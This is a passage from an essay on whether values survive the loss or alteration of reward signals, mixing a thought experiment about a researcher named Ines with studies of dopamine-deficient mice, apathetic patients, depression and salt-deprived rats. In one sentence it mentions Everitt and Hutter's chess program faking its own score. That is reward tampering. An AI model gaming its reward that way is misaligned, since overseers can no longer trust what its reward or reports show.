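Suppose she starts 95 per cent sure that she values research. A day in the laboratory normally has a 20 per cent chance of leaving her unmoved if she does value research, and an 80 per cent chance if she doesn't. If nobody has told her about the loss, one such day should reduce her confidence to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83 per cent. After four such days, her confidence should be about 7 per cent, although her stored estimate has fallen only to 0.66. The calculation exaggerates the drop in confidence because it treats each day as separate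 evidence, when one cause, such as flu, could explain all four. Still, her belief could fall faster than her stored estimate.

In the thought experiment, Ines knows that her reward signals have vanished. Every day will feel unrewarding whether or not she values research, so that feeling is no evidence either way, and she should remain 95 per cent sure that she values it. Her belief could then last for years after her estimates had fallen almost to zero.

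### Why would she use the controller?

The messaging app's cache can't refill the database by itself. The app's owner has to want the messages back, and the reasons for wanting them aren't stored in the cache or the database. Ines has no separate owner, so the motive has to come from her. While her stored estimates are high, they can give her one, because a future with exciting research still looks good to her. As the estimates approach zero, she loses that motive, because that future looks no better to her than one spent staring at a wall.

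Her belief that she values research might still motivate her. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* presents a theory of values, and one of its authors, answering another reader, sketched how people make decisions under it. They choose what has the highest expected value, averaging over uncertainty about their own values as they would over any other uncertainty. Suppose a life with research is worth 1 to Ines if she values research and 0 if she doesn't. If she is 95 per cent confident that she values it, restoring her excitement about research is worth 0.95 to her, however far her stored estimates have fallen. On this account, she has a motive to use the controller as long as her belief lasts.

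Human brains may not work this way. If a planner's scores for outcomes come partly from cached values, as Rigoli suggests, then knowing that she values research might leave Ines as unmoved as knowing that a stranger does. The question resembles a long-running philosophical dispute over whether a belief can move someone to act without an accompanying desire, and patients who have lost part of their reward signalling provide some evidence on it.

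Ines might not need much of a motive, though, because effort, boredom and the risk of failure would no longer produce negative signals. Her estimates of how unpleasant they are would therefore also fade with experience. If every option scores zero, a very weak preference is enough to decide what she does. But if she has no preference at all, she may never pick up the controller, or may program whatever signals come to mind.

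It would therefore be safer for her to set the controller in advance to restore her old rewards automatically after a week unless she cancels. A friend who was able to use the controller could also restore them. Both plans rely on motives that are still intact, either her own before the loss or her friend's afterwards. Promising herself a holiday for restoring her rewards would not help, because by then she won't care about holidays, and a threat would work no better.

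### The mind that never had rewards

In the reply, the mind that never had rewards is meant to show why Ines is different. Neither of them has any reward signals now, so the difference must lie in her past or in what it left behind. But the example removes everything at once, because this mind has no past rewards, no stored estimates, and no beliefs about its values or commitments to them. Defenders of every view can therefore agree that it has no reason to choose one program over another.

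A better test would supply some of these without the others. Suppose a machine builds an exact copy of Ines just after the loss. The copy has never received a reward signal, but it has her stored estimates and beliefs, remembers reporting the mistake, and intends to restore her excitement about research.

If a person's values consist of her history of reward, Ines values honesty and her copy values nothing, even though both would use their controllers in the same way and give the same reasons. If values consist of the brain's present tendency to produce reward signals, neither has any. Ines would have lost hers the moment her signals stopped, so it would be a mistake to say she should restore the signals because of what she values. A defender could avoid both results by saying, with Pober, that stored estimates are enough for wanting something, so Ines and her copy both have values. But in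 the author's comparison, this makes the cache the source of truth instead of the database.

Someone could also change a stored value without changing any rewards. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* considers giving a person's concept of the moon a much higher valence than anything else she cares about, including justice, friendship and food. Her other valences came from a lifetime of updates that trace back to circuits deep in her brain, but the essay predicts that her plans, and eventually her philosophy of life, would come to center on the moon.

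The database comparison fits this case well as long as Ines's reward system works. The moon's new valence is like a forged message in the cache. If nothing about the moon is rewarding, her estimate of its value should fall each time it disappoints her, much as an engineer would overwrite the forgery from the database. In this sense, reward corrects stored estimates when the two disagree. But if someone made the same change after she had lost her reward signals and could no longer compute prediction errors, disappointment would never correct it. She might then write a love of the moon into her new reward stream, and her rewards would confirm it from then on.

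### Changing the story

Small changes to the thought experiment separate the views more clearly. In the table, "evidentialism about reward" means de Font-Reaulx's version, because Wentworth and Lorell's version is a form of the reward-grounded view.

| What happens to Ines | Reward-grounded view | Evidentialism about reward | Self-endorsed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses her rewards but keeps her memory | Her values survive if past rewards or stored estimates count, but not if only present responses do | Basic value is unchanged, and she still has her estimates of it | Her values survive while she endorses them |
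| She also loses her memory and stored estimates | Her values survive only if past rewards count | Basic value is unchanged, but she has no estimates of it | Her old values are gone |
| The loss lasts for decades | Unclear, because the silence could be a change in her values or a fault in the signal | Basic value is unchanged | Her values survive if she stays committed to them |
| Someone secretly rewrites her rewards | Her values change, unless the rewriting counts as interference | Basic value is unchanged, and the new signals may mislead her | Her values survive until she stops endorsing them |
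| She chooses new rewards on purpose | The new rewards can give her new values | The new rewards make nothing more valuable, but may be more accurate | She gains new values if she endorses them |

If Ines loses her memory as well, her friends might give her an old diary in which she wrote that she could not imagine life without research. It is hard to believe that the diary describes what she values now even if it means nothing to her, but this follows if past rewards determine her values. Her reason for following the diary seems more like our reasons for respecting a dead woman's wishes. De Font-Reaulx would treat the diary as useful testimony about basic value from someone who had more evidence. But if basic value depends on facts about the individual's mind, he would have to explain which of those facts remain.

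If Ines's loss lasts for decades, Wentworth and Lorell's criteria conflict. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* treats lasting bodily changes in a person's rewards, such as those that come with ageing, as changes in values. It treats sudden disruptions of a familiar kind, such as a drug rush, as faults in the signal. Ines's loss is lasting and bodily, but it is also sudden. Looking for the shortest description of her rewards doesn't settle the question, because "her values ended on 3 May" and "her signal failed on 3 May" are equally short and either would explain why she has had no rewards since.

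Defenders of the self-endorsed view can more easily account for the decades without reward signals, but they still face a difficulty. Watson thinks that someone who is never inclined to act on a supposed value may not hold it. If Ines says every year that honesty matters to her but lies whenever it is convenient, her endorsement is now only words. But if she keeps telling the truth for thirty years without reward signals, even when it disadvantages her, it would be strange to say that a fault in her midbrain means she doesn't value honesty.

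The secret rewriting is worse for her than silence, because she has no reason to discount the new signals. Suppose an intruder sets her controller to give a reward of 1 for flattering a colleague and 0 for honest criticism, while Ines believes she has her old rewards back. Her stored estimates start at 0 for flattery and 1 for criticism. With a learning rate of 0.1, they are 0.52 and 0.48 after seven experiences of each. Before long she may sincerely endorse flattery, believing she has found out what she really cares about. A defender of the self-endorsed view could reply that this endorsement counts only if she would keep it after learning about the intruder. But people's ordinary values also have causes they don't know about, and some of those values might fail the same test.

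The reader asked how someone could treat her reward stream as evidence of anything if she had made it, and that question becomes pressing when Ines chooses her new rewards herself. If she writes in a thrill at solving problems because she believes she values solving them, the thrill cannot confirm that belief, any more than a barometer with its needle glued in place can show the weather. The faked score of Everitt and Hutter's chess program was uninformative for the same reason. But if Ines copied her new rewards from brain recordings made before the loss, she could learn something, because the recordings might contain a reaction she had forgotten.

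She could also learn from a program she wrote herself, since people often fail to foresee what their own instructions imply. Suppose she programs a reward for helping students and then feels pleased when she helps one cheat. She discovers that she wrote the wrong rule, but she can recognise this only by a standard that did not come from the rule.

Another reader of the essay suggested that the brain learns such a standard in early life. On this view, it learns which kinds of thing are worth valuing, such as knowledge and love, and which are not, such as planet-sized heaps of paperclips. It also learns to accept some changes in values, such as developing sexual desire at puberty, and to reject others, such as becoming addicted to heroin. Reward helps to build this ability, but a reflective adult can use it to overrule reward, whereas a toddler who somehow understood reward would maximise it.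 This would explain why Ines might write in a love of astronomy but never a love of paperclips. However, the reader gave no evidence that the ability exists, and Frankfurt's willing addict apparently lacks it or has learnt a different version.

The purpose of a new reward also matters. If Ines programs herself to take a small pleasure in labelling samples so that she will keep better records, the reward serves a concern for accuracy she already has. A passion for chess, added on a whim, serves no earlier concern. On the reward-grounded view, she will come to value chess once the pattern is established, even if she regrets the whim and resents every hour at the board. On the self-endorsed view, she has given herself a craving rather than a value. But people also take up chess because a flatmate happens to own a board, and nobody thinks their love of the game is any less their own. If Ines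 plays happily for ten years and is glad she wrote the program, defenders of both views can agree that she values chess, although her gladness may itself be an effect of the program.

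## What happens to people and animals that lose much of their reward signalling?

No patient has lost every reward signal, as Ines does in the thought experiment. Illness, injury and genetic engineering remove some of reward's functions in the brain and leave the rest working, so what we can learn about values from each case depends on which functions were lost.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

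Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred mice that have almost no dopamine. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled the gene for an enzyme that mice need to make dopamine, then restored the enzyme only in cells that use it to make noradrenaline, a related chemical messenger. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they barely moved and stopped eating. Minutes after an injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, they became more active and ate more than ordinary mice did. According to Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999), in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, untreated mice starve to death at about three weeks old, even when tasty food is within reach.

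Food still means something to these mice. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that the mice prefer water sweetened with sugar or saccharin to plain water. Unpleasant events still affect them too. When experimenters dipped their tails in hot water, the mice pulled them out faster than ordinary mice did.

Researchers keep the mice alive with daily L-dopa and test them 18 to 24 hours after a dose, when their dopamine has fallen below 1 per cent of the normal level. Caffeine gets the mice moving without restoring dopamine, so researchers can test whether they learn. *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) describes an experiment in which mice received morphine in one chamber and salt water in another, then could wander between the two. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*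 (Siobhan Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment with two levers, only one of which delivered food, and an earlier experiment with a T-shaped maze. In all three experiments, the mice in the table had almost no dopamine during training.

| What there was to learn | Tested on caffeine, without dopamine | Tested after L-dopa |
|---|---|---|
| Which arm of the maze held food | Chose an arm at random | Chose the right arm from the first day |
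| Which chamber came with a low dose of morphine | No clear preference | Preferred that chamber |
| Which lever delivered food | No preference for the working lever | Learnt it gradually over several days |

In the maze and the chambers, the mice learnt something that they did not act on until they had dopamine again. At higher doses of morphine, they preferred the morphine chamber even without dopamine. Hnasko and his colleagues conclude that dopamine helps animals to seek rewards, but that they can enjoy rewards and learn about them without it. Kent Berridge's *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) uses the maze results to reach a similar conclusion about learning. The lever results fit that conclusion less well. Mice without dopamine pressed the working lever, then roamed around the box before they came across the pellet, and they took longer to reach it over the days. They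 may have failed to connect the press with food that they found so much later. When Siobhan Robinson and colleagues used a virus to restore dopamine mainly in the dorsal striatum, an area deep in the brain that helps to select actions, the mice learnt which lever to press and worked as hard for food as ordinary mice.

These mice still had dopamine for part of each day. Their daily L-dopa restores it for about eight hours, so dopamine was present between training sessions and could have helped the mice retain what they had learnt.

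Even so, like Berridge's rats, the mice still liked sweetness but hardly pursued it, so something like the reward, r, had survived. On Pober's version of the reward theory, a mouse that expected food in one arm of the maze wanted that food, even while it chose an arm at random. Schroeder, who identifies desires with the organisation of the dopamine system, could say much the same, because Zhou and Palmiter found that the dopamine neurons and their connections looked normal, although the neurons had no dopamine to release. On both views, a want can apparently exist for a time in an animal that does almost nothing to satisfy it.

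### People who act only when prompted

Mice can't show whether a belief or an endorsement outlasts the loss of motivation, because they have no opinions about what they value, but people with damage to the basal ganglia might. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells that receive dopamine and help to turn motives into actions. They include the striatum and a neighbouring structure called the pallidum.

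The French neurologist Dominique Laplane reported the first case in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) describes the patient as a 25-year-old businessman who suffered brain damage after a wasp sting. He would lie awake on his bed for hours, asking nothing and showing no interest in anyone. When prompted, he could play bridge at a high level. Laplane's report describes a "mental vacuum" in a man whose intellect and feelings were otherwise almost normal. He also had strong compulsions, so he had not lost every impulse to act. In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) call this inability to start one's own thoughts and actions the most severe form of apathy, and distinguish it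 from apathy caused by difficulty making plans.

Loss of reward signalling can override even the motive to stay alive. A man known as Mr. M stopped swimming and came within seconds of drowning. He later told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore," according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*.

Schmidt and her colleagues tested whether such patients fail to register rewards or fail to act on them. They compared 13 patients who had damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides of the brain with 13 Parkinson's patients who were off their medication. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a handle. In another, participants could win various sums of money, and a harder squeeze won them more. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates arousal.

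| | Parkinson's patients (13) | Patients with basal ganglia damage (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted their grip to instructions | Yes | Yes, no differently from the Parkinson's group |
| Skin responded to the sum on offer | Yes | Yes, no differently from the Parkinson's group |
| Squeezed differently for different sums | Yes | No |

The patients with basal ganglia damage were strong enough to squeeze harder and sweated in response to the money, but the size of the prize made no difference to their grip. Schmidt and her colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects action from the evaluation of rewards. With 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the skin responses. Sweating also shows only that a sum affected someone, not that he liked the prospect of winning it.

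If this conclusion is right, these patients support the self-endorsed view less than they might seem to. Suppose one of them still valued his children. The reward-grounded view could explain why, because his brain still evaluates rewards even though he doesn't act on them. Better evidence for the self-endorsed view would be a patient who still valued something after his brain had stopped evaluating rewards.

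Other patients seem to have lost more than the connection to action. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 64-year-old retired police officer who, after small strokes, never asked for food, even after more than a day without it. When he ate, he seemed equally satisfied with dishes he used to like and dishes he used to dislike. Unlike the mice, which still preferred sweetened water, he no longer appeared to prefer one taste to another.

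### "I only eat by principle"

Habib's other early patient was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and fine cooking. After small strokes in the same part of the brain, he lost interest in all of it and did not recover during more than seven years of observation. He would sit silently in front of his neurologist until asked a question, and then answer briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had thought of nothing.

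But he still forced himself to get up, taught some of his classes and attended board meetings, although he never spoke first. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said, adding that he ate "by principle".

Of these patients, the professor comes closest to what the self-endorsed view predicts. He had apparently lost his desire for food and work, but he still did some of what he thought he should. If his own account is right, his principles could motivate him without those desires.

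His behaviour could have other explanations. He called his teaching a routine, and situations can trigger a routine whatever the person thinks of it. His family and colleagues expected him to turn up, and patients like him respond to prompts from other people. He may also have kept a weak form of Byrnes's Approval Reward. To test whether principle moved him, someone would have had to give him a new duty that he agreed was important, with nobody to remind him of it. Judging by his silence at board meetings, he might well have left it undone.

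His words also don't show whether he still cared about his subject. Someone who says he ought to teach may believe that teaching matters, or only that his contract requires it. Over seven years he never complained about losing his old enthusiasm, but he had lost all initiative and never started a conversation about anything else either. He wouldn't have volunteered a regret even if he had one, so his silence is little evidence that he no longer endorsed that enthusiasm.

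Schmidt and her colleagues note that patients with this condition usually recognise that their behaviour has changed radically, yet don't feel bored, frustrated or depressed about it. They may react normally to good or bad news and then return to their neutral state. A father who looks pleased to hear that his daughter has passed her exams, and then never mentions her again, seems to care about her in some sense. He still has a response that Arpaly and Schroeder would count as a sign of desire, but he has lost the tendency to think about her that usually accompanies love.

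Habib cites a case that makes a general loss of mental ability a less likely explanation for such indifference. A 58-year-old travelling salesman had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the cortex. At first his memory and reasoning were also impaired. They improved over the next year, but he remained indifferent to his family, his business and his own illness.

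### Apathy in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys dopamine neurons, and medication can partly make up for the loss. Researchers can therefore compare the same patient's choices with more dopamine and with less, which they can't do with someone whose stroke damage is permanent.

*The anatomy of apathy* (2018) explains that an apathetic person may refuse an effort for more than one reason. Suppose someone will climb a hill if the value of the view to her outweighs the effort. If the view has a value of 5 and the effort has a weight of 4, she goes. She stays at home if the value of the view falls to 3, or if it remains at 5 but the weight of the effort rises to 6. Her family would see the same refusal in both cases. Researchers separate the two reasons by offering many combinations of reward and effort and looking at which ones a person turns down.

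Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, asked patients whether they would squeeze a handle with different amounts of force for different rewards. The researchers estimated the level of effort each person would accept half the time for a given reward. Patients were willing to exert more effort for a reward when they had taken their medication.

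For *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (2018), Le Heron, Plant and colleagues gave a similar test to 39 patients, some of whom had apathy. According to the review *Moving, fast and slow* (2023), apathetic patients mainly turned down offers of small rewards, while dopamine medication mainly made patients accept large rewards that required a lot of effort. This suggests that apathy is not simply a shortage of dopamine, because medication would then have mainly made patients accept more of the small rewards.

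*Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) reports a test of 62 Parkinson's patients, with and without depression. Those with depression accepted fewer offers because the size of the reward influenced them much less, and dopamine medication did not correct this. Raising dopamine therefore doesn't restore all of reward's effects.

These results are a problem for any simple version of the reward-grounded view. A patient may refuse an offer before his morning dose and accept it afterward. If his values were his brain's present responses to reward, they would rise and fall with his medication several times a day. More plausibly, his values stay the same while his ability to act on them varies. Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, because they look for the shortest description of a person's whole reward stream, and "he values this, but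 his signals weaken between doses" is short. Their answer works less well for apathy that lasts ten years, because the weak signals then make up much of the stream.

The effort tests also measure something narrower than what a patient cares about. A woman might refuse to squeeze a handle for small change but still phone her sister every evening. *The anatomy of apathy* mentions evidence that people who rarely start things for themselves are less willing to make an effort for their own benefit, whereas those with social apathy are less willing to make an effort for other people. A single motivation score would hide this difference. Choices about money also don't show whether a patient who has given up the piano still believes that music matters to him. To find out, researchers would have to ask him, both on and off medication, and compare his answers with how much he plays.

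### What depression takes away

Anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, is one of the main symptoms of depression. In some recent studies, the problem starts when a person looks ahead to an experience, before the point of enjoying it.

In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026), 52 patients with depression and 51 healthy people rated how much they wanted and liked food, from first anticipating it to eating it. The patients wanted the food less in advance than the healthy people did, but liked it no less when they ate it. Once the food was available, the patients' wanting rose relative to the healthy group's.

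In terms of the learning model, these patients resemble Marge, who expected nothing from frog legs and then enjoyed them. But Marge's estimate rose after one dinner, and a depressed man who enjoys his breakfast should also expect more from the next one. If he enjoys breakfast for months and still expects little from it, either his brain isn't learning from the enjoyment as it should, or something such as low mood keeps lowering his estimate.

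The two versions of the reward theory of desire also differ on his case. On Pober's version, he has partly stopped wanting breakfast, because his brain predicts little reward from it. On Arpaly and Schroeder's, he wants it as much as ever, because his brain still registers it as a reward when it comes. This makes their version more attractive than it seemed in Marge's case. When a depressed father doesn't look forward to seeing his children but is glad once they arrive, most of us would say he never stopped caring about them.

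Depression can also reduce pleasure itself, at least in some people, so the finding about food may not extend to everything they used to enjoy. In *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* (2026), people with anhedonia found a task no more effortful than a comparison group did, but their liking for it fell more steeply as the effort increased. They also reported less pleasure in general, both when looking forward to things and when experiencing them. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* (2025) used pictures of puppies as rewards for young people. Those who had difficulty looking forward to things wanted and liked the pictures less and were less willing to work for them. Those who reported little enjoyment of things when they happened liked the pictures less but did not want them significantly less.

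Depressed people's statements about themselves are also hard to interpret. In the study of effort, people with anhedonia performed about as well as the others but rated their own performance lower. If depression makes people underrate their performance, it may also make them underrate their love for their friends. A woman who says during a depression that she has never really cared about anyone may be wrong, and she may say so herself when she recovers. But her judgement after recovery isn't neutral either, since she makes it when her friends are rewarding again. Asking people the same questions before, during and after an episode, and asking their friends how they behaved, would give better evidence than ratings of snacks and puppies taken on one occasion.

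### Knowing what is right without being moved

The professor said he acted because he ought to. People with another kind of brain damage seem to know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. The damage affects the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that tracked progress towards a balanced zoo in Juechems's experiment. In 1985 Eslinger and Damásio described a patient with damage to this area and nearby tissue who had lost much of his motivation and could no longer manage complex social situations. Patients with damage higher up or further to the side in the frontal lobes did not have these problems.

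These patients often keep their intelligence and can reason well about practical matters, yet they repeatedly make bad decisions in their own lives. The philosopher Adina Roskies used them to test motivational internalism. The strong form of this claim is that anyone who judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it, even if a stronger motive wins (*Moral judgment and motivation*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, someone who promises to tell the truth and then lies would still have felt some pull towards honesty.

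Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that internalists face a dilemma. They can weaken their claim, for example by restricting it to people in whom judgement and motivation work together normally, but then it has almost no content. If they keep the strong claim, the patients are counterexamples, because they make normal moral judgements but are not inclined to act on them.

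If that view is right, Ines may not use the controller once her stored estimates have faded. Her belief that she values research was supposed to give her a reason to use it, but the patients' cases suggest that someone could hold such a belief, and even agree that she ought to act on it, without picking the controller up.

One reply is that the patients do not really make moral judgements. When a patient says that stealing is wrong, he may be reporting what other people think, as an atheist can say that eating meat on Good Friday is a sin. Michael Cholbi similarly denies that the patients have moral beliefs. He thinks internalism is the best explanation of why people who have moral beliefs are usually motivated by them, so a lack of motivation suggests that the belief is missing. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that even on his own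 assumptions, Cholbi can't explain how the patients behave unless he accepts that they have moral beliefs.

Roskies seems right to resist this reply. Before their injuries, the patients presumably believed, in the same way as anyone else, that stealing was wrong. They still apply the idea correctly afterwards, and it would be odd if they had forgotten what "wrong" means but kept the rest of their vocabulary. Internalists who conclude from the loss of motivation alone that the belief is gone are assuming what they need to prove.

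A different reply is harder for her to answer. A patient who answers correctly in a clinic is discussing an imaginary dilemma at leisure. When he is about to spend his savings on a bad investment, he may never stop to form the judgement that would have restrained him. The strong claim also requires only that a judgement provide some motivation, which can be too weak to affect what he does. His bad decisions show that his judgements often fail to control his behaviour, but not that they give him no motivation at all, which is much harder to establish.

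A moral judgement is not the same as a value. On the theory Raibley describes, a person values honesty only if an emotional attitude towards it helps guide her actions. A patient who agrees that honesty is right but feels nothing about it would not value it by this standard, and perhaps not by Watson's either. The patients are therefore a problem mainly for the view that believing something is good is enough for valuing it.

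### Would they choose to get it back?

A dancer who loses the use of her legs still values dancing, as we can tell because she misses it. The professor's case is harder to judge. He could move, but nothing he said suggests that he missed his work, and his illness may have taken away his ability to miss things along with his enthusiasm.

Both views could have explained any answer he gave. If he had said that his research still mattered to him, a defender of the reward-grounded view could have pointed to the reward responses that such patients keep, or said that he was only remembering what he used to value. If he had said that it no longer mattered, a defender of the self-endorsed view could have replied that the damage left his mind blank for hours and so kept him from reflecting on his commitments. The other conditions raise similar doubts because they affect more than reward signalling.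 Parkinson's disease also slows movement, depression makes people judge themselves more harshly, and damage to the thalamus can impair memory.

More useful evidence might come from offering patients a choice. People with basal ganglia damage answer sensible questions when asked, so a doctor could ask the professor whether he would take a harmless pill that made him love his subject again, then leave the pill on the table. If he said yes and took it, he would have acted on a value that had lost most of its appeal to him. If he said yes but didn't take it, he would have kept the belief without being moved to act on it. If he said he didn't mind either way, it would be hard to argue, on the self-endorsed view, that he still valued his subject, unless he changed his mind when prompted to think it over.

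Parkinson's patients already make a choice a little like this one. A man who takes his tablet while his dopamine is low is restoring some of his own motivation, much as Ines would with her controller. But the tablet also eases his stiffness, and his wife may have reminded him to take it. Researchers would learn more from an apathetic patient whose movement was already under control and who could choose, without a reminder, whether to take something that affected only his motivation.

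## What happens when reward signals are changed instead of lost?

A taste that normally acts as a punishment can become a reward within a day if the body starts to need it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this fact to test whether animals can suddenly want something they have only ever disliked. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.)

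Researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever a metal lever came out of one wall with a particular sound, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. When a lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, the rat got sugar water. A third lever was followed by no liquid. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

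After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when something tastes good. They showed no new interest in the other two levers, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted such salty water again.

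A shortage of salt reverses rats' reward signal for salty water. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salty water normally lowers the firing of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting rate, but in rats short of salt, it produces bursts even larger than those for sugar.

Cached values alone can't explain why the rats approached the lever so soon. After dozens of disgusting squirts, the lever's stored estimate should have been strongly negative, and the rats had not yet had a pleasant squirt to raise it. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the brain adjusts what it has learnt for the state of the body each time it meets a cue. If nothing of value follows the squirt, the model reduces to:

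pull of the cue = learnt value + log κ

The factor κ stands for the body's state. Suppose the learnt value is −1 and the logarithm is to base 10. When the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull stays at −1. If salt shortage raises κ to 100, the pull becomes −1 + 2 = 1 without any new learning. But κ must rise for salt and not for sugar, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain does this. A later model, *Reward Bases*, keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward and weights each one by the body's state.

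Other evidence supports the idea that the adjustment is immediate. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release soon after rats had eaten their fill, before the cue had been paired with food again.

### Rats that have to taste it first

In other experiments, rats do not adjust until they have tried the reward in their new state. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, let some rats try a flavoured drink when thirsty and others when not thirsty. All the rats then learnt, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. The experimenters then let half of each group drink as much water as they liked, and tested all the rats with the lever disconnected.

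| State when they first tried the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |

The rats in the third row were no longer thirsty, but they pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. Only rats that had already tried the drink when they weren't thirsty pressed less. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use the term incentive learning for the way an animal has to find out by experience how good something is in a given state. Each row had only eight rats, so the exact percentages mean little, but the researchers had found the same pattern with hunger.

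Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the salt lever reminded the rats of the taste itself, not only of how bad it had been, so their brains could evaluate the taste afresh. Rats deciding whether to press for a drink may instead rely on their memory of how good the drink was, which stays the same until they drink again.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how good a plan is, which the brain learns from experience and can attach to distant outcomes. The other kind is specific and bodily, such as "salt is about to enter my mouth", and prepares the animal to salivate or gag. An inborn circuit at the base of the brain receives the bodily predictions and follows a rule like "if short of salt and about to taste some, treat this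 as good". The circuit can do this without any experience of salt shortage, but only if the bodily prediction reaches it.

According to Byrnes, these predictions fade within seconds or when the animal has other things to do first. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as the lever withdrew, so the prediction was strong. A rat pressing for a drink still has to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes cites a study in which rats that had learnt to press for food when hungry kept pressing when full, but seldom opened the flap to get it. He also retells Dickinson's story of eating watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drinking too much wine and being sick. The next morning Dickinson set off happily to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls.

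*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) tested the effect of distance more directly. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. An injection then made them ill. The next day they performed the second action less but did not cut back on the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness also cut back on the first action.

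Byrnes isn't sure that timing explains the whole difference. Salt and thirst may work differently, or the rats may sometimes have been slightly low on salt as they grew up and learnt from their ordinary feed that salt tastes better when they're short of it. He thinks the second explanation is less likely but worth checking. If it were right, the rats' attraction to the lever would be less novel than it looks.

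### Did the rats' values change?

The rats don't seem to have been trying to keep their salt level steady, though they may have valued a steady level all along by Wentworth and Lorell's compression criterion. A rat that aimed at a steady level of water would stop working for a drink once it had drunk enough, but the rats in the third row of the table kept working. Chewing a dry metal lever also does nothing to relieve a shortage of salt. The benefit of a steady balance explains why the circuit evolved, but nothing suggests that the rats had that balance as a goal.

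More plausibly, the rats had a conditional preference, for salt when they were short of it and against it otherwise. People have many preferences like this, and nobody thinks a woman's values change when she puts on a coat in winter. On both versions of the reward theory of desire, the rats' aversion still turned into a desire, because their brains had begun to treat salt as a reward. So a complete reversal in what an animal wants may not show whether anything deeper has changed. Unlike the rats, people whose reward signals change have opinions about what they now want. They may approve of a new desire, fight it or decide that it was theirs all along.

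### New desires from Parkinson's drugs

Dopamine agonists are drugs that directly activate the brain's dopamine receptors. They ease the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists*, a French study found that 51.5 per cent of patients who had taken the drugs developed such a problem within five years, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who had never taken them. Surveys of current symptoms give lower figures. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites a large study in which 17 per cent of patients on agonists were affected. The two figures are compatible because the five-year figure also includes people who have recovered.

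The disease can't be the whole cause, because these drugs are also linked to compulsions when doctors prescribe them for tumours of the pituitary gland. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) found that the odds of a compulsion were about 2.4 times as high in patients with these tumours who took the drugs. The link was clearest for compulsive sexual behaviour and uncertain for gambling.

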